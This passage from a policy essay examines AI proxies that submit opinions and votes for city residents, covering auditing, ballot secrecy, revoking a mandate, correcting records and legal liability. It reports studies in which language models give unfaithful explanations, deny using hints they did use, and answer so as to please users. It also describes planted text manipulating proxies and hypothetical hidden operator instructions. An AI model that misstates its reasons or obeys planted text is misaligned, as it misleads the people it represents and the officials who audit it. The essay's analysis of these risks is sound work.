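Auditors can run other tests without involving the nurse. They might ask her proxy whether the library should keep its evening hours and, in a separate session, whether it should close earlier. If the proxy answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong, whatever she thinks. They can also reorder the options, substitute synonyms or add an irrelevant sentence to see whether the proxy's answer changes.

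*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) shows why pairs of opposite questions are useful. Language models sometimes contradict themselves by giving the same answer to both questions, with a different argument for each. A reader who saw only one of the arguments might find it convincing. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer do better, but still make such mistakes.

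People are sensitive to wording too. The American pollster Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that more people opposed allowing public speeches against democracy than supported forbidding them. A proxy that wavers where its owner would also waver may be an accurate copy, but the city should not want any vote to depend on a choice of synonym. If the answer changes in, say, three of ten rewordings, the proxy should ask its owner instead of submitting anything.

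A program that always gives lighting 50 points would pass all of these tests for every resident in the city, so passing them is not evidence that a proxy is faithful. These rewording tests can rule out proxies whose answers depend on trivial details, but only held-out questions can show whether a proxy's stable answers match the nurse's own.

### Why a proxy's explanation is weak evidence

The proxy's explanation of why it gave up library hours may not give the real reason, though asking for one would be much easier. A language model produces an explanation as it produces any other text, by generating words that fit what came before. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes such explanations as unlikely to come from real introspection. It adds that asking for an explanation may itself change the decision, and that models may give a coherent but misleading reason because their answers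 tend to please the user.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had six small open models read short profiles, choose one to answer a question, and state what was missing from a profile they had rejected. In about 32 per cent of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. If a proxy rejected a plan for "not mentioning the library", an auditor could make the same check by reading the plan.

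In cases where the fact really was missing, Rastogi then added a sentence that supplied it. If the stated reason had driven the choice, the model should have become more willing to pick that profile. In one of the three main sets of tests, the added fact changed the choice clearly more often than an irrelevant sentence did. In the other two, the difference was not statistically significant. The tests used small models and trivia questions, so the rates may not apply to the models behind current proxies, but the method would still apply.

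More encouragingly, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model in the main tests, explanations helped people predict the model's behaviour on similar questions. For the best models, they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. An explanation therefore gives an auditor a useful lead, which they can test by changing the fact the proxy cited.

A proxy's explanations are least reliable when someone has tampered with the material it reads. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models denied seeing any hints in a question while using those hints to answer it. If planted text turned a proxy against the library, the proxy might likewise give an ordinary budgetary reason. The log must preserve what the proxy read, because its explanation might leave out the text that changed its decision.

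The agent's reports of its own confidence have a similar weakness. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that changing the framing could change a model's reports about its own state even when that state stayed the same. Auditors will learn more by counting how often the agent's answer changes.

### How an audit trail can become a receipt

The sample entry would be dangerous in a public election. If the nurse could prove how her proxy voted, a party could buy her vote and a violent husband could demand to see the proof. Without proof, a buyer can't check whether people who took the money voted as agreed. The right to inspect her own log, which protects her in a consultation, would give her that proof in an election.

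Storing only the hash of her vote would not solve this. A yes-or-no vote has two possible hashes, so anyone could compute both and see which one was in the log. The software could combine the vote with a long random number before computing the hash. But anyone who knew that number could prove what the vote was, including the nurse if she could get the number from the log.

Cryptographers call a voting system receipt-free if a voter cannot prove how she voted even when she wants to. Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra introduced the idea in 1994. Paper ballots mostly have this property, unless the voter takes a photograph in the booth. Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson proposed a stricter standard, coercion resistance, in 2005. In their scheme, a threatened voter can hand over a fake credential, and the system silently leaves any vote cast with it out of the count.

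Voters also want evidence that the system counted their votes. End-to-end verifiable voting provides it without a receipt that reveals how they voted. In a typical electronic version, the voter's device encrypts her vote and gives her a tracking code. Officials publish every encrypted vote with its code, so she can look for hers. They then add up the votes in encrypted form, decrypt only the total, and publish a mathematical proof that the total is right. Takoma Park, Maryland, used a paper-based version in its 2009 city election.

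She cannot tell from the tracking code whether the device encrypted the choice she made, so before casting the ballot she can challenge the device to reveal what it encrypted. A challenged ballot no longer counts, and she fills in another. The device must complete the encryption before she reveals whether she will challenge it, so it cannot cheat without risking detection. As with the held-out questions, if a system altered 5 per cent of ballots, 59 random challenges would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it.

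A verifiable voting system is also receipt-free if nothing the voter keeps can reveal her choice. Designers find it hard to combine the two properties, especially online, where somebody may be watching her screen. Some verifiable systems are not receipt-free, so they suit only elections where coercion is unlikely, such as those of a professional society.

### The operator still knows the vote

Receipt-freeness and verifiable voting protect a choice after the voter has made it. When an AI proxy chooses, the vote usually exists on the operator's computers before it is encrypted. A receipt-free system may prevent the nurse from proving how she voted, but the operator could still sell a list of 50,000 votes without involving her. Hackers could steal the list, or a government could demand it. A sister who votes on her behalf, as France and Britain allow, also knows her vote, but the sister knows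 only a few people's votes, while the operator could search its whole list by neighbourhood.

Verifiable voting can confirm that officials counted the yes the proxy submitted, but not that the nurse would have voted yes herself. To compare the vote the proxy cast with her own answer, an auditor would have to see both, which would break the secrecy of the ballot.

Deleting the vote afterwards would offer limited protection, because anyone with the nurse's memory file and the same model could run the agent again and would probably get the same vote. This wouldn't prove how the nurse voted, but an employer deciding whom to dismiss may not need proof. A written instruction such as "yes on the lighting bond" is even closer to a receipt.

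The agent could run on the nurse's own phone, so that the company never received the vote. It could also run in a sealed part of a server's chip designed to keep the operator out, although she would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Neither arrangement stops someone beside her from demanding to see the screen. Estonia deals with this risk in its online elections by letting people vote again. Only the last online vote counts, and a paper ballot replaces any online vote. A voter whose husband controlled her proxy could visit a polling station alone, but she would have to make the trip that the proxy was supposed to save her.

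An auditor can still test a proxy with invented ballots and compare a whole group's proxy votes with what its members say they wanted. Suppose 56 per cent of the votes cast by one supplier's proxies were yes, but in an anonymous survey of 1,000 randomly chosen users, about 60 per cent say they would have voted yes. The gap is larger than the survey's margin of error of about three points, so it would justify an investigation without exposing any individual's vote. The comparison would miss errors that cancelled out, and some people would lie or refuse to answer the survey.

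In a secret ballot, a proxy that only advises is much safer than one that votes. The company would know what its software recommended and probably what the nurse thinks, but she would make the final choice alone in the booth, and no log would contain it.

### Records that can be public

Open consultations avoid most of this conflict because the submissions are usually public. The city could publish each proxy's opinion with the name of the model that wrote it, the dates and limits of the mandate, and whether the resident approved the final text. Journalists could then check whether thousands of comments share the same wording, or whether a single model wrote most of the objections to a hostel. The interview and the memory file should stay private, because they contain much more than the nurse chose to tell the city.

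Public comments can still expose people to pressure. A tenant may not want her landlord to read her agent's views on rent control, and a permanent, searchable record makes them easier for him to find. The city could publish her submission under a pseudonym and let the auditor check the token behind it. This would slightly weaken public scrutiny, because neighbours could no longer ask her whether the opinion was really hers.

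A vote that decides how to spend a city's money needs more secrecy than a comment. A developer who wants a playground beside its flats could pay residents for their points, then use a public log to check that they voted as agreed. For such votes, the city should check each token and its points, then separate them and publish only totals and test results. Residents could still volunteer to answer the held-out questions, because nobody would pay for their answers about an imaginary budget.

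## Withdrawing a mandate and correcting what was done under it

An audit that finds a mistake helps the nurse only if she can still act on it. She may want to cancel her proxy's mandate, take back something the proxy sent, or both. These are separate acts, so if she cancels the mandate on 14 March, the opinion her proxy sent on 13 March stays in the city's file until somebody changes it.

### How an agent's authority ends

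The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, allows a principal to end an agent's authority at any time, even if she agreed not to. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice. As an exception, company law lets a shareholder make some voting proxies irrevocable, for example to secure a debt. A city should not allow irrevocable civic mandates, because they would remove the instant recall that liquid democracy depends on.

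After the nurse revokes the agent's mandate, other people may still reasonably believe that it acts for her because of something she told them earlier. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and it lasts until the belief stops being reasonable. If she told the city that Northside Civic's agent speaks for her, and later told only Northside to stop, the city could fairly treat the agent's next submission as hers. The California Civil Code's *Termination Of Agency* (2010) also protects people who deal with an agent in good faith. These rules developed mainly for business dealings and apply to a consultation only by analogy, but they show that she has to tell the city as well as Northside.

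They also assume an agent who can understand what he is told. If the nurse types "stop speaking for me" into the chat, the language model might save it as a remark about street lighting. The mandate should therefore include a way to revoke it that bypasses the model, such as a button that cancels the agent's credentials. It should also treat any clear message to the agent as notice to the company.

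Death also ends an agent's authority, but again only once the agent has notice. A human agent usually learns of the death, while a proxy on a weekly schedule would keep joining consultations. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative fiction about agents on blockchains, a bereaved relative complains, "My father is dead and his agent has not noticed." A registry of deaths in the story passes each agent to an heir, which gives thieves a reason to forge deaths, so the designers add a waiting period in which the supposedly dead person can prove she is alive. A civic mandate should pass to nobody, so thieves would have less to gain, but an opponent could still silence a resident by reporting her dead just before a vote closes. The city should pause her proxy and let her submit in person while it checks the report.

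Loss of capacity follows a similar rule. The agent's authority ends when it learns that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable, unless she signed a document that keeps the authority in force. A proxy that talks to the principal every week might notice the first signs. If it does, it should stop acting and have a person contact her, because software that declared her incapable would be taking away her say based on a guess.

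An agent also loses authority when circumstances change so much that it should realise the principal would no longer agree. Suppose the city pays for lights near the school out of another budget. The nurse's sister would see at once that 50 points for lighting no longer made sense. A proxy could notice this only if its memory recorded why the nurse wanted lighting and it checked whether that reason still held.

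Under the Restatement, a company's authority as an agent normally ends when it begins to close down. If the supplier, Northside, closed down and sold its servers and user files, the buyer would need a new mandate from the nurse.

### Revocation as a procedure

Zhang and Xu require revocation to do three things: invalidate the agent's credentials, stop whatever it has pending, and trigger any duty to delete data or limit how long the company keeps it. The user must also keep her underlying account, so dismissing a proxy should never cost the nurse her own access to the city's website. With the duty to tell the city added, the full procedure has five steps:

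1. The company records the time of the revocation, and the agent starts nothing new.
2. The identity provider cancels the agent's delegation token, along with any authority the agent has passed to other software.
3. The company halts pending acts, such as a comment scheduled for the next morning.
4. The company or the identity provider notifies the city and any other body where the agent has been active. Each body confirms when it stopped accepting the agent's submissions.
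5. The company deletes the data it no longer needs and locks the rest.

Stopping an agent may not halt its pending acts. Suppose the agent has given a comment to a delivery service that will post it at 9:00. The nurse presses stop at 8:00, the agent's program ends, and her app reports success. The comment still appears at 9:00, because the service accepted it while the token was valid and does not recheck the token before posting.

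Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, reproduced this failure in a small test suite without real outside services. Late acts still went through when the software only sent a cancellation or only retired the authority at its source. The receiving system blocked them when it had its own barrier. Zhu and Wang propose that every receiving body install such a barrier and report which acts it had already accepted. The revocation's status is then "finished", "not finished" or "unknown", and a missing reply never counts as "finished". The nurse's app should likewise show when the city has not confirmed the revocation. Even a finished revocation does not undo the acts that the city accepted earlier.

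Some agents will serve several people. If an agent speaks for nine tenants and one of them, the nurse, withdraws, it has to stop speaking for her but continue for the other eight. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA, which keeps a shared agent running as long as another person has independently authorised it. A joint letter the agent has already sent should lose her name and from then on count as the view of eight tenants.

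The city needs to check who is asking to revoke a mandate, because an impostor could use revocation to silence its owner. France's check is strict. According to Service-Public's *Proxy voting*, a voter who wants to end a proxy must prove her identity again, at a police station or court or with a certified digital identity, and if she has made several proxies she must end them all. A software proxy could have a pause button that works immediately without any check, and require a login only for permanent cancellation. A French voter who just wants to vote herself doesn't have to cancel anything, as long as she reaches the polling station before her proxy does. A consultation could go further and let a participant's own submission automatically replace her proxy's, even if the proxy submitted first.

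#### Deleting and keeping data

The nurse may keep her proxy but no longer want longer library hours. If the software simply erases that preference, the agent may infer it again from her remark that she likes the library. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps withdrawn preferences and marks them as retracted. In one of its case studies, this allowed the agent to recognise a withdrawn preference in three different wordings and avoid acting on it.

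If a user dismisses her proxy altogether, the company no longer needs her memory file to speak for her, but she may need it to prove that the proxy misrepresented her. Estonia's *Riigikogu Election Act*, which governs parliamentary elections, handles a similar conflict by requiring officials to keep electronic votes for a month after election day, or longer if complaints are still open, and then destroy them. A proxy company could likewise lock her file on the day she leaves, give her a copy, and delete its own when the time for complaints runs out.

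### Four reasons to disown a statement

The nurse might object to an opinion in the city's file for any of four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| What happened | What to do about the statement | What else to repair |
|---|---|---|
| She changed her mind | Replace it; it was accurate when the proxy sent it | Mark the old view in the memory as withdrawn |
| The proxy misunderstood her | Correct it, and note that it was never her view | Correct the memory and check other statements that relied on it |
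| The proxy exceeded its mandate | Treat it as never sent, unless she chooses to adopt it | Pause the agent and find out why the limit failed |
| Someone manipulated the proxy | Set it aside and run the agent again without the planted text | Keep the evidence and check every proxy that read the same text |

The city cannot always tell from a log whether the nurse changed her mind or was misunderstood, because often only she knows what she thought last week. She might also blame the software for an opinion that has become embarrassing. Until the consultation closes, the city does not need to ask which happened, since she can replace the statement in either case.

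A proxy can misunderstand its principal and still act with authority. Under the Restatement, an agent has authority if it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act as it does. A proxy that gave up library hours after an ambiguous interview may therefore have been authorised, even though it was wrong. The nurse has a good claim to a correction, but she cannot say that nobody acted for her.

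She has a stronger claim if her mandate covers only the budget and the proxy objects to the hostel. The city might reply that the proxy seemed to be authorised, but apparent authority requires that belief to be reasonable. If the proxy's token lists the consultations it may join, the city could have checked by reading the token. Officials dealing with a human agent often have to rely on what he says he may do.

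The nearest official procedure deals with comments sent in the names of people who never submitted them. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a recommendation from a US government advisory body, would let those people ask an agency to remove or anonymise the comments, even after the deadline. The agency would note the change in its public file. If it had relied on the comment, it would keep an anonymous version there so that readers could see what had influenced the rule. This would suit the hostel objection. If the proxy only misunderstood her, removal would take her out of a consultation she wanted to join, so a correction attached to the original would serve her better.

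Manipulation needs the fastest response because the same planted text may reach thousands of proxies. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel an agent's tokens, and those of any agents it has delegated to, as soon as its behaviour looks suspicious. But a false alarm on the last evening for submissions would silence thousands of residents, and an official could trigger one deliberately. The city should tell everyone affected and give them extra time to submit. The nurse should leave her proxy's memory alone, because its record of her views was correct. If she responds to a manipulated opinion by telling the agent how much she loves the library, she will distort that record.

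### One consultation from submission to decision

The nurse's mandate runs from 1 to 21 March. Suppose the city holds all proxy submissions for three days before publishing them and stops accepting them on 18 March, three days before residents' own deadline.

| Date | Stage | What the nurse can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Her proxy submits an opinion and points | Change or withdraw them before anyone else reads them |
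| 16 March | The city publishes the submission and others respond | Replace or withdraw it; the city marks the old version as superseded |
| 18 March | The city stops accepting submissions from proxies | Submit her own, which overrides her proxy's |
| 21 March | The consultation closes and her mandate ends | Report a misunderstanding, an unauthorised act or manipulation, but no longer change her mind |
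| 9 April | The council decides | Have the record corrected and ask the council to reconsider |

Residents can't be allowed to change their minds after 21 March, because those who saw the totals could move their points to tip the result, and the consultation would never settle. The other three complaints can continue because they concern what she wanted before the deadline, which her interview and the proxy's log may help to establish. She has to file them herself or authorise someone to do it, since her proxy no longer has a mandate.

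A late correction should reopen the result only if the error was large enough to change it. If lighting beat the playground by 4,000 points and the nurse's proxy gave lighting 20 too many, the city can correct her record and leave the result alone. If the same model made the same mistake for 300 residents, the 6,000 disputed points exceed the margin, and the city should recalculate before the council meets. Once the council has signed a contract for the lamps, a correction may change only the record.

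### Replacing a vote before the count

Estonia, which has held binding online votes since 2005, has the best-tested model for revocation before a vote closes. According to the State Electoral Office's *Introduction to i-voting*, online voting runs from Monday morning to Saturday evening of election week. A voter can replace her online vote as often as she likes in that time, and since 2021 she has also been able to override it with a paper ballot on Sunday. She never has to give a reason, so officials don't have to decide whether she changed her mind, made a mistake or voted under pressure.

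Estonia's president refused to sign the rule into law in 2005, arguing that it gave online voters an advantage over people who could vote only once. The Supreme Court of Estonia's *Constitutional judgment 3-4-1-13-05* (2005) upheld the rule because each voter still has only one vote counted.

An AI proxy could not use this system lawfully. Under the *Riigikogu Election Act*, "a voter votes on their own", and the electoral office forbids voters from giving their identity codes to anyone else. But a city can copy the timetable, in which the riskier channel closes first, leaving time to overrule it through a more trustworthy one. The nurse's consultation does this by setting an earlier deadline for proxies. Without that deadline, a proxy could submit one minute before closing, and she would have no time to use her right to correct the submission.

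She would also need a way to overrule the proxy without depending on its supplier. In November 2026, the Estonian court took a similar view of private intermediaries when it blocked voting by phone in the 2027 election (Daily Baltic, *Court blocks mobile voting in Estonia’s 2027 parliamentary elections*, 2026). It objected mainly because voters would have had to get the app from Google's and Apple's stores, on the companies' terms.

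#### Why a secret vote cannot come back

The Estonian court compared an online vote to a ballot inside two envelopes. The inner envelope is the encryption that hides the choice, and the outer envelope is the voter's digital signature. While both are in place, officials can find the nurse's earlier vote and cancel it without learning what it was. Before the count, they check that each person has only one vote left, remove the signatures, and only then decrypt the votes.

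After that, nobody can withdraw her vote because nobody can tell which one is hers. If officials kept a list linking voters to their votes, they could find hers, but they could also see how she voted, and so could anyone who stole or demanded the list. Asking her how she voted and subtracting that vote from the total would be no better, because she could lie.

The remaining remedy is to annul the result and vote again. Estonia's election law, published in the official gazette Riigi Teataja, allows the National Electoral Committee to declare electronic results invalid and hold a repeat vote after a serious violation. If planted text had reversed thousands of proxies' votes in a secret ballot, a city would likewise have to let the result stand or hold a new vote. A single resident whose proxy misunderstood her would have no remedy, which is a strong reason to make her confirm any secret vote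 before the proxy casts it.

### When nobody looks

All these rights depend on the nurse noticing that something is wrong, and hardly any of Habermolt's users revised what their agents had written. Four measures might help, but most use up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

Suppose a nurse gets a notice each time her agent acts, and the agent acts 200 times a year and gets four of those acts wrong. If checking one act takes two minutes, checking them all takes nearly seven hours, which may be more than she would have spent on the few consultations she cares about. If she checks 20 at random, she will find fewer than one of the four errors on average. If software picks the 20 riskiest and they include half the errors, she will find two in 40 minutes. A notice is more useful before an important act than after it, because she can stop the act before other people respond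 to it.

Choosing the riskiest acts is difficult. Habermolt's weekly email chooses them by comparing each act with the agent's memory of the user. This can catch acts that conflict with that memory, but it will miss acts that follow a mistaken memory.

An expiry date ends a mandate even if the person who gave it pays no attention. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) propose designs for controlling agents that build expiry into the delegation. Some human proxies already expire. In France, a proxy for a voter on a municipal roll lasts at most one year, whereas Britain also allows a permanent one, according to the government's guidance, *How to vote*. If someone dies or loses interest at a random moment, a one-year mandate continues for six months on average. A one-month mandate continues for about two weeks, but has to be renewed twelve times a year. Expiry also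 takes representation away from people who are too busy to renew, the people proxies were meant to help. Expiry is still the better default, because people who lose an unused proxy are back where they were before, while a forgotten proxy keeps putting opinions on record in their names.

Renewal catches errors only if it involves more than pressing a button. Once a year, the company could show the nurse three of her proxy's recent statements, including the one most likely to be wrong, and ask whether each is still her view. This would take about five minutes. Companies would rather have mandates renew automatically, as subscriptions do, so the city should refuse mandates that renew this way.

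The fourth measure saves the nurse time. Low and colleagues point out that the more active an agent is, the more work it takes to correct its past statements one by one. They suggest dividing the agent's memory into separate entries and linking each entry to the statements it shaped. When the nurse corrected the entry about the library, the software could then list the opinions that entry had shaped.

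A link may show only that the agent read an entry, not that the entry changed what it wrote. The company could check by running the agent again with the corrected memory and comparing the results, which takes computing time but none of her time. It might then tell her in a single message that the correction would alter three of her proxy's 40 statements, and that two of those three consultations were still open. She could approve both replacements at once, but for the closed consultation she could only ask the city to attach a note.

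For a single consultation, an end date and one notice before the proxies' deadline are probably enough. A standing mandate also needs annual renewal and linked memory. Someone who cannot spare an hour a year for this should choose a proxy that only drafts or advises, because a mistake in a draft does no harm until she sends it.

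## Who answers for what a proxy does

After the city's file is corrected, someone may still have to explain the mistake, pay to put it right or lose a contract over it. Agency law, the rules about one person acting for another, only partly settles who that is, because it was made for people and companies.

### Why a program is not an agent

Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agency relationship arises when one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees to do so. Both must be legal persons, which include companies and governments. DeMott concludes in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. It is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

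An employer can escape liability when an employee goes off on what lawyers call a "frolic" of his own. DeMott argues that this excuse does not extend to a malfunctioning program, which is nothing like that employee even if neither its user nor its designer foresaw the malfunction.

The rule makes sense for a fax machine, which its owner sets up and switches on. The nurse's proxy runs on the computers of its supplier, Northside Civic, and follows instructions that Northside wrote. Northside is also using the software, and because it is a legal person, it could be her agent, with the program as its instrument. Northside will probably state in its terms of service that it only rents her a tool, but that wording does not decide whether it is her agent. If Northside has agreed to act on her behalf and she can instruct and stop it, she has a fair argument that it owes her an agent's duties.

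### Authority before and after the act

An agent has what lawyers call actual authority when it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to do something, as with the nurse's 50 points for lighting. A language model probably doesn't believe anything, so a court would presumably ask what Northside, or a sensible reader of the mandate, would have understood the principal to want.

Apparent authority is an outsider's reasonable belief that an agent may act for a principal. It can outlast a revocation, but it must be based on something the principal did. DeMott describes a railway company that let a man take away scrap railcars and received a bad cheque for about $115,000. He had written from an email address at another firm, so the railway sued that firm. The railway lost because giving someone an email address is not enough to show outsiders that he may buy railcars for the firm. Similarly,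 the nurse's name at the bottom of a comment is poor evidence that she sent an agent if the agent typed the name, and CiviClick's comments had this weakness.

The doctrine can also work against the nurse. In another of DeMott's cases, a recording company secretly told its agent to hire singers only on unusual terms. He hired them on ordinary terms, and the company was bound. Likewise, a limit that the nurse mentions only to Northside may not protect her against the city.

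A principal ratifies an act by approving it afterwards, and it then counts as if she had authorised it from the start. Suppose the proxy objects to the hostel without permission, and the nurse reads the objection, agrees with it and tells the city so. This ratifies the objection only if she knows the important facts and adopts the whole of it, so she cannot keep the first paragraph and disown the second. Silence sometimes counts as approval, but a user who never opened a notice did not know what she was approving, so a supplier should not be able to claim that she ratified everything in it. Ratification can also come too late, because residents could otherwise wait for the result and adopt only the acts that had helped them.

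None of these doctrines helps with an act that the law does not let people delegate. Under the Restatement, an agent's performance of such an act does not count as the principal's. If software marks the nurse's ballot in a public election, she has therefore not voted at all, rather than cast a badly authorised vote.

### Rules written for contracts

Online shopping forced lawmakers to deal with automated acts long ago. Every American state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments count the acts of a person's software as that person's own. The comments explain that this stops anyone from attributing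 a record to a machine instead of "the person operating or programing the machine", but different people operate and program the nurse's proxy. The drafters foresaw programs that learn and act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

The United Nations trade law commission adopted a newer model law in 2024 that countries can enact (UNCITRAL, 2025). It takes account of systems run by outside companies. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the law attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The accompanying guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. On those factors, the action could be attributed to either the nurse or Northside. The model law separates attribution from liability and leaves any claim against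 the system's supplier to other law.

These rules don't fit votes and public comments well. The American act covers transactions between two or more people, including dealings with government, but its commentary excludes one-sided acts. The nurse is not making a deal with the city when she sends an opinion, so the act probably does not apply.

Applying it by analogy would not help much either. A bookseller that ships 1,000 books on a faulty order has lost something, so it is often fair to make the buyer bear the mistake. A city that receives a false opinion has given nothing in exchange for it, so holding the nurse to that opinion would protect nobody and would make the consultation less accurate. Money is also a poor remedy, since nobody can refund a misrepresented view, and the person it hurts most may be a parent who never used a proxy. A contract can be valid even if nobody read it, but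 a consultation exists to find out what residents think.

Two rules are worth borrowing for proxies. The American act lets someone undo a mistake she made while dealing with another party's program if the program gave her no chance to correct it. This encourages sellers to add a confirmation screen, and a city could require one for proxies. An optional UNCITRAL rule prevents a party from relying on an automated action if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

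### Five candidates

Each party should answer for a mistake according to what it could have done about it. The parties are the nurse, the provider, the model's developer and the city, and may also include an organiser who brings proxies to a particular decision, such as a campaign group or a landlord.

| Party | What it controls | What it can know | What others can make it do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represented person | The mandate and the choice of provider | Her own views, and what the proxy reports to her | Confirm or correct a statement |
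| Provider | Instructions, memory, limits and the date of each update | How all its proxies behave before and after a change | Hand over logs, repair errors, pay, or leave the consultation |
| Model developer | Training, new versions and the retirement of old ones | How the model tends to behave, but not what residents asked for | Announce changes, share test results, keep old versions running |
| Organiser | Whom it recruits, what it pays for and sometimes the instructions | Its own aims and what it asked the provider to do | Disclose its role, and pay penalties if it deceived people |
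| Public body | Which proxies it admits and how much weight it gives them | Patterns across all providers | Give reasons, correct the record, consult again |

The represented person should seldom be held responsible for a proxy's mistake. She knows her own views best, but she sees only one submission at a time and cannot inspect the model. She should be held responsible if she caused a falsehood, for example by telling her proxy to claim falsely that a car had hit her daughter.

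Providers will reply that users could have checked. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court rejected a similar defence in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own expression. Northside's case is less clear, since its software writes in the nurse's name. Schneier contrasts phone companies, which are not liable for what callers say, with newspapers, which choose the words they print. Northside falls between the two, because its software chooses the words for an opinion that is supposed to be the nurse's.

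Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that the liability gaps for AI agents are especially serious for model developers. There is some reason to hold developers less responsible here, because the company that trained the model also sells it for unrelated uses, such as finding recipes, and cannot know that the nurse cares about library hours. But the company may be the only party able to test what positions a new version takes on housing before anyone uses it.

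*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but that experts doubt American law covers agents that go rogue. Lawsuits seem a particularly weak remedy for civic mistakes, because hardly anyone will sue over 20 misplaced points and a court may find no injury it can compensate. A city with the power to suspend a provider can act without proving that anyone lost money.

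### An update in the middle of a consultation

Suppose the city asks residents about a planning rule that would allow four-storey flats along bus routes. Northside runs proxies for 6,000 of them, and 3,600 proxies support the rule while 2,400 oppose it. Northside then moves from model 4.1 to model 4.2, and the proxies revise their submissions overnight. Now 2,100 support the rule and 3,900 oppose it, although no resident has said anything new. The council rejects the rule by one vote and cites public opposition.

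The nurse's mandate ended when the model changed, so her revised submission had no actual authority. A neighbour who accepted terms that allow any update has a weaker formal case, but he did not agree to change his mind about flats. Neither could have noticed the change overnight. The city should ask them only what they think of the rule.

Northside should answer first, because it chose to update the model during an open consultation. It could have run the new model privately on the existing submissions and stopped when a quarter of them changed sides. It should now restore the old version, contact all 6,000 users, hand over its logs and pay the city's costs. Under the Restatement, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. By analogy, Northside should not be able to tell the nurse to complain to a developer she has never dealt with.

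The developer's share depends on what it told Northside. If the developer replaced the model without changing its name, Northside had no warning and should be able to recover much of the cost. If the developer announced the new version and published tests showing a shift on housing, Northside has no excuse. The two companies can divide the bill by contract, as long as the residents do not have to wait for them to agree.

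If a homeowners' association had paid for the proxies and got Northside to add a line about parking to their instructions on the night of the update, the association would have bought the shift, and both organisations should face penalties. California's ban on false representation would be relevant only if they knowingly used AI to fake human participation. An association that only paid for subscriptions would bear much less responsibility, though residents should still know who paid.

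The city also bears some responsibility. It did not choose the model, but its officials counted the submissions even though 1,500 reversals in one night, all from one provider, should have made them suspicious. UNCITRAL's optional rule supports this view, since the city should have known that the residents did not expect the reversals.

If the provider is held responsible first for what a proxy does, Northside may become afraid to update its models at all, even to fix a security hole. A city could reduce that risk by freezing models during open consultations but allowing urgent repairs, provided that Northside compares submissions from before and after each repair.

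### Duties of loyalty

The update was accidental in the first version of the case, but someone paid for it in the second. Clients cannot easily tell whether something was an accident or was paid for, which is partly why lawyers and trustees owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put another person's interests ahead of their own. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue that personal AI agents should work on similar terms. A platform agent serves the company that controls it. An agent advocate acts only for its user, ideally on her own device or in an encrypted cloud, and could carry a credential certifying that it has a fiduciary responsibility to her.

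Their paper is mainly about shopping, search and social media. Lazar, who argued alongside Manuali against proxies in official decisions, can consistently want a loyal agent to book his flights without wanting one to vote on his behalf.

Under the Restatement, a loyal agent may not take a benefit from a third party for what it does in its position, act for the other side, or use confidential information for its own purposes. Northside therefore could not accept money from a property developer to favour the playground beside its flats, or sell the nurse's memory file to a campaign. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) lists personalised marketing and training new models as ways AI agents may misuse what users tell them. Pattison and colleagues add that an agent oversteps if it uses its user's access to collect training data for its provider. In a consultation, that data would include other residents'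 opinions.

Hidden instructions are harder to catch. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical shopping agent whose operator has told it to prefer certain sellers even when they charge more. The civic equivalent might be a provider with a city hall contract that tells its proxies to soften criticism of the mayor. The nurse could read every submission her proxy made and not suspect that such an instruction existed.

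Sometimes every AI company has a stake in the decision, so switching providers would not help much. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, for example, one of the priorities that people could fund was higher taxes on AI companies, though nothing suggests that this conflict of interest affected the result. For questions like this, a city could accept only submissions that people write themselves.

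A provider can also have clients on both sides. Northside may speak for both the nurse and the parent who wants the playground. The Restatement permits this if the agent tells both clients and deals fairly with each. That seems workable while the proxies only divide points. But when they bargain, Northside decides how stubborn each proxy is, and few people would hire a lawyer who also set the other side's tactics.

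Informed consent can excuse a conflict of interest, as it can for fund managers. Under the Restatement, the consent must concern a particular act or a foreseeable type of act, so permission for "us and our partners" to do anything helpful would not be enough.

#### A bill, and the case against it

Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill along these lines, the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) from his office would let users of large online platforms appoint an agent as their authorised representative on those platforms. A summary from his office (2026) also describes a duty of loyalty and limits on making money from users' data. The bill probably wouldn't cover a city's own consultation website, which is unlikely to count as a large online platform, but it could serve as a model for rules on civic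 proxies. It will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January.

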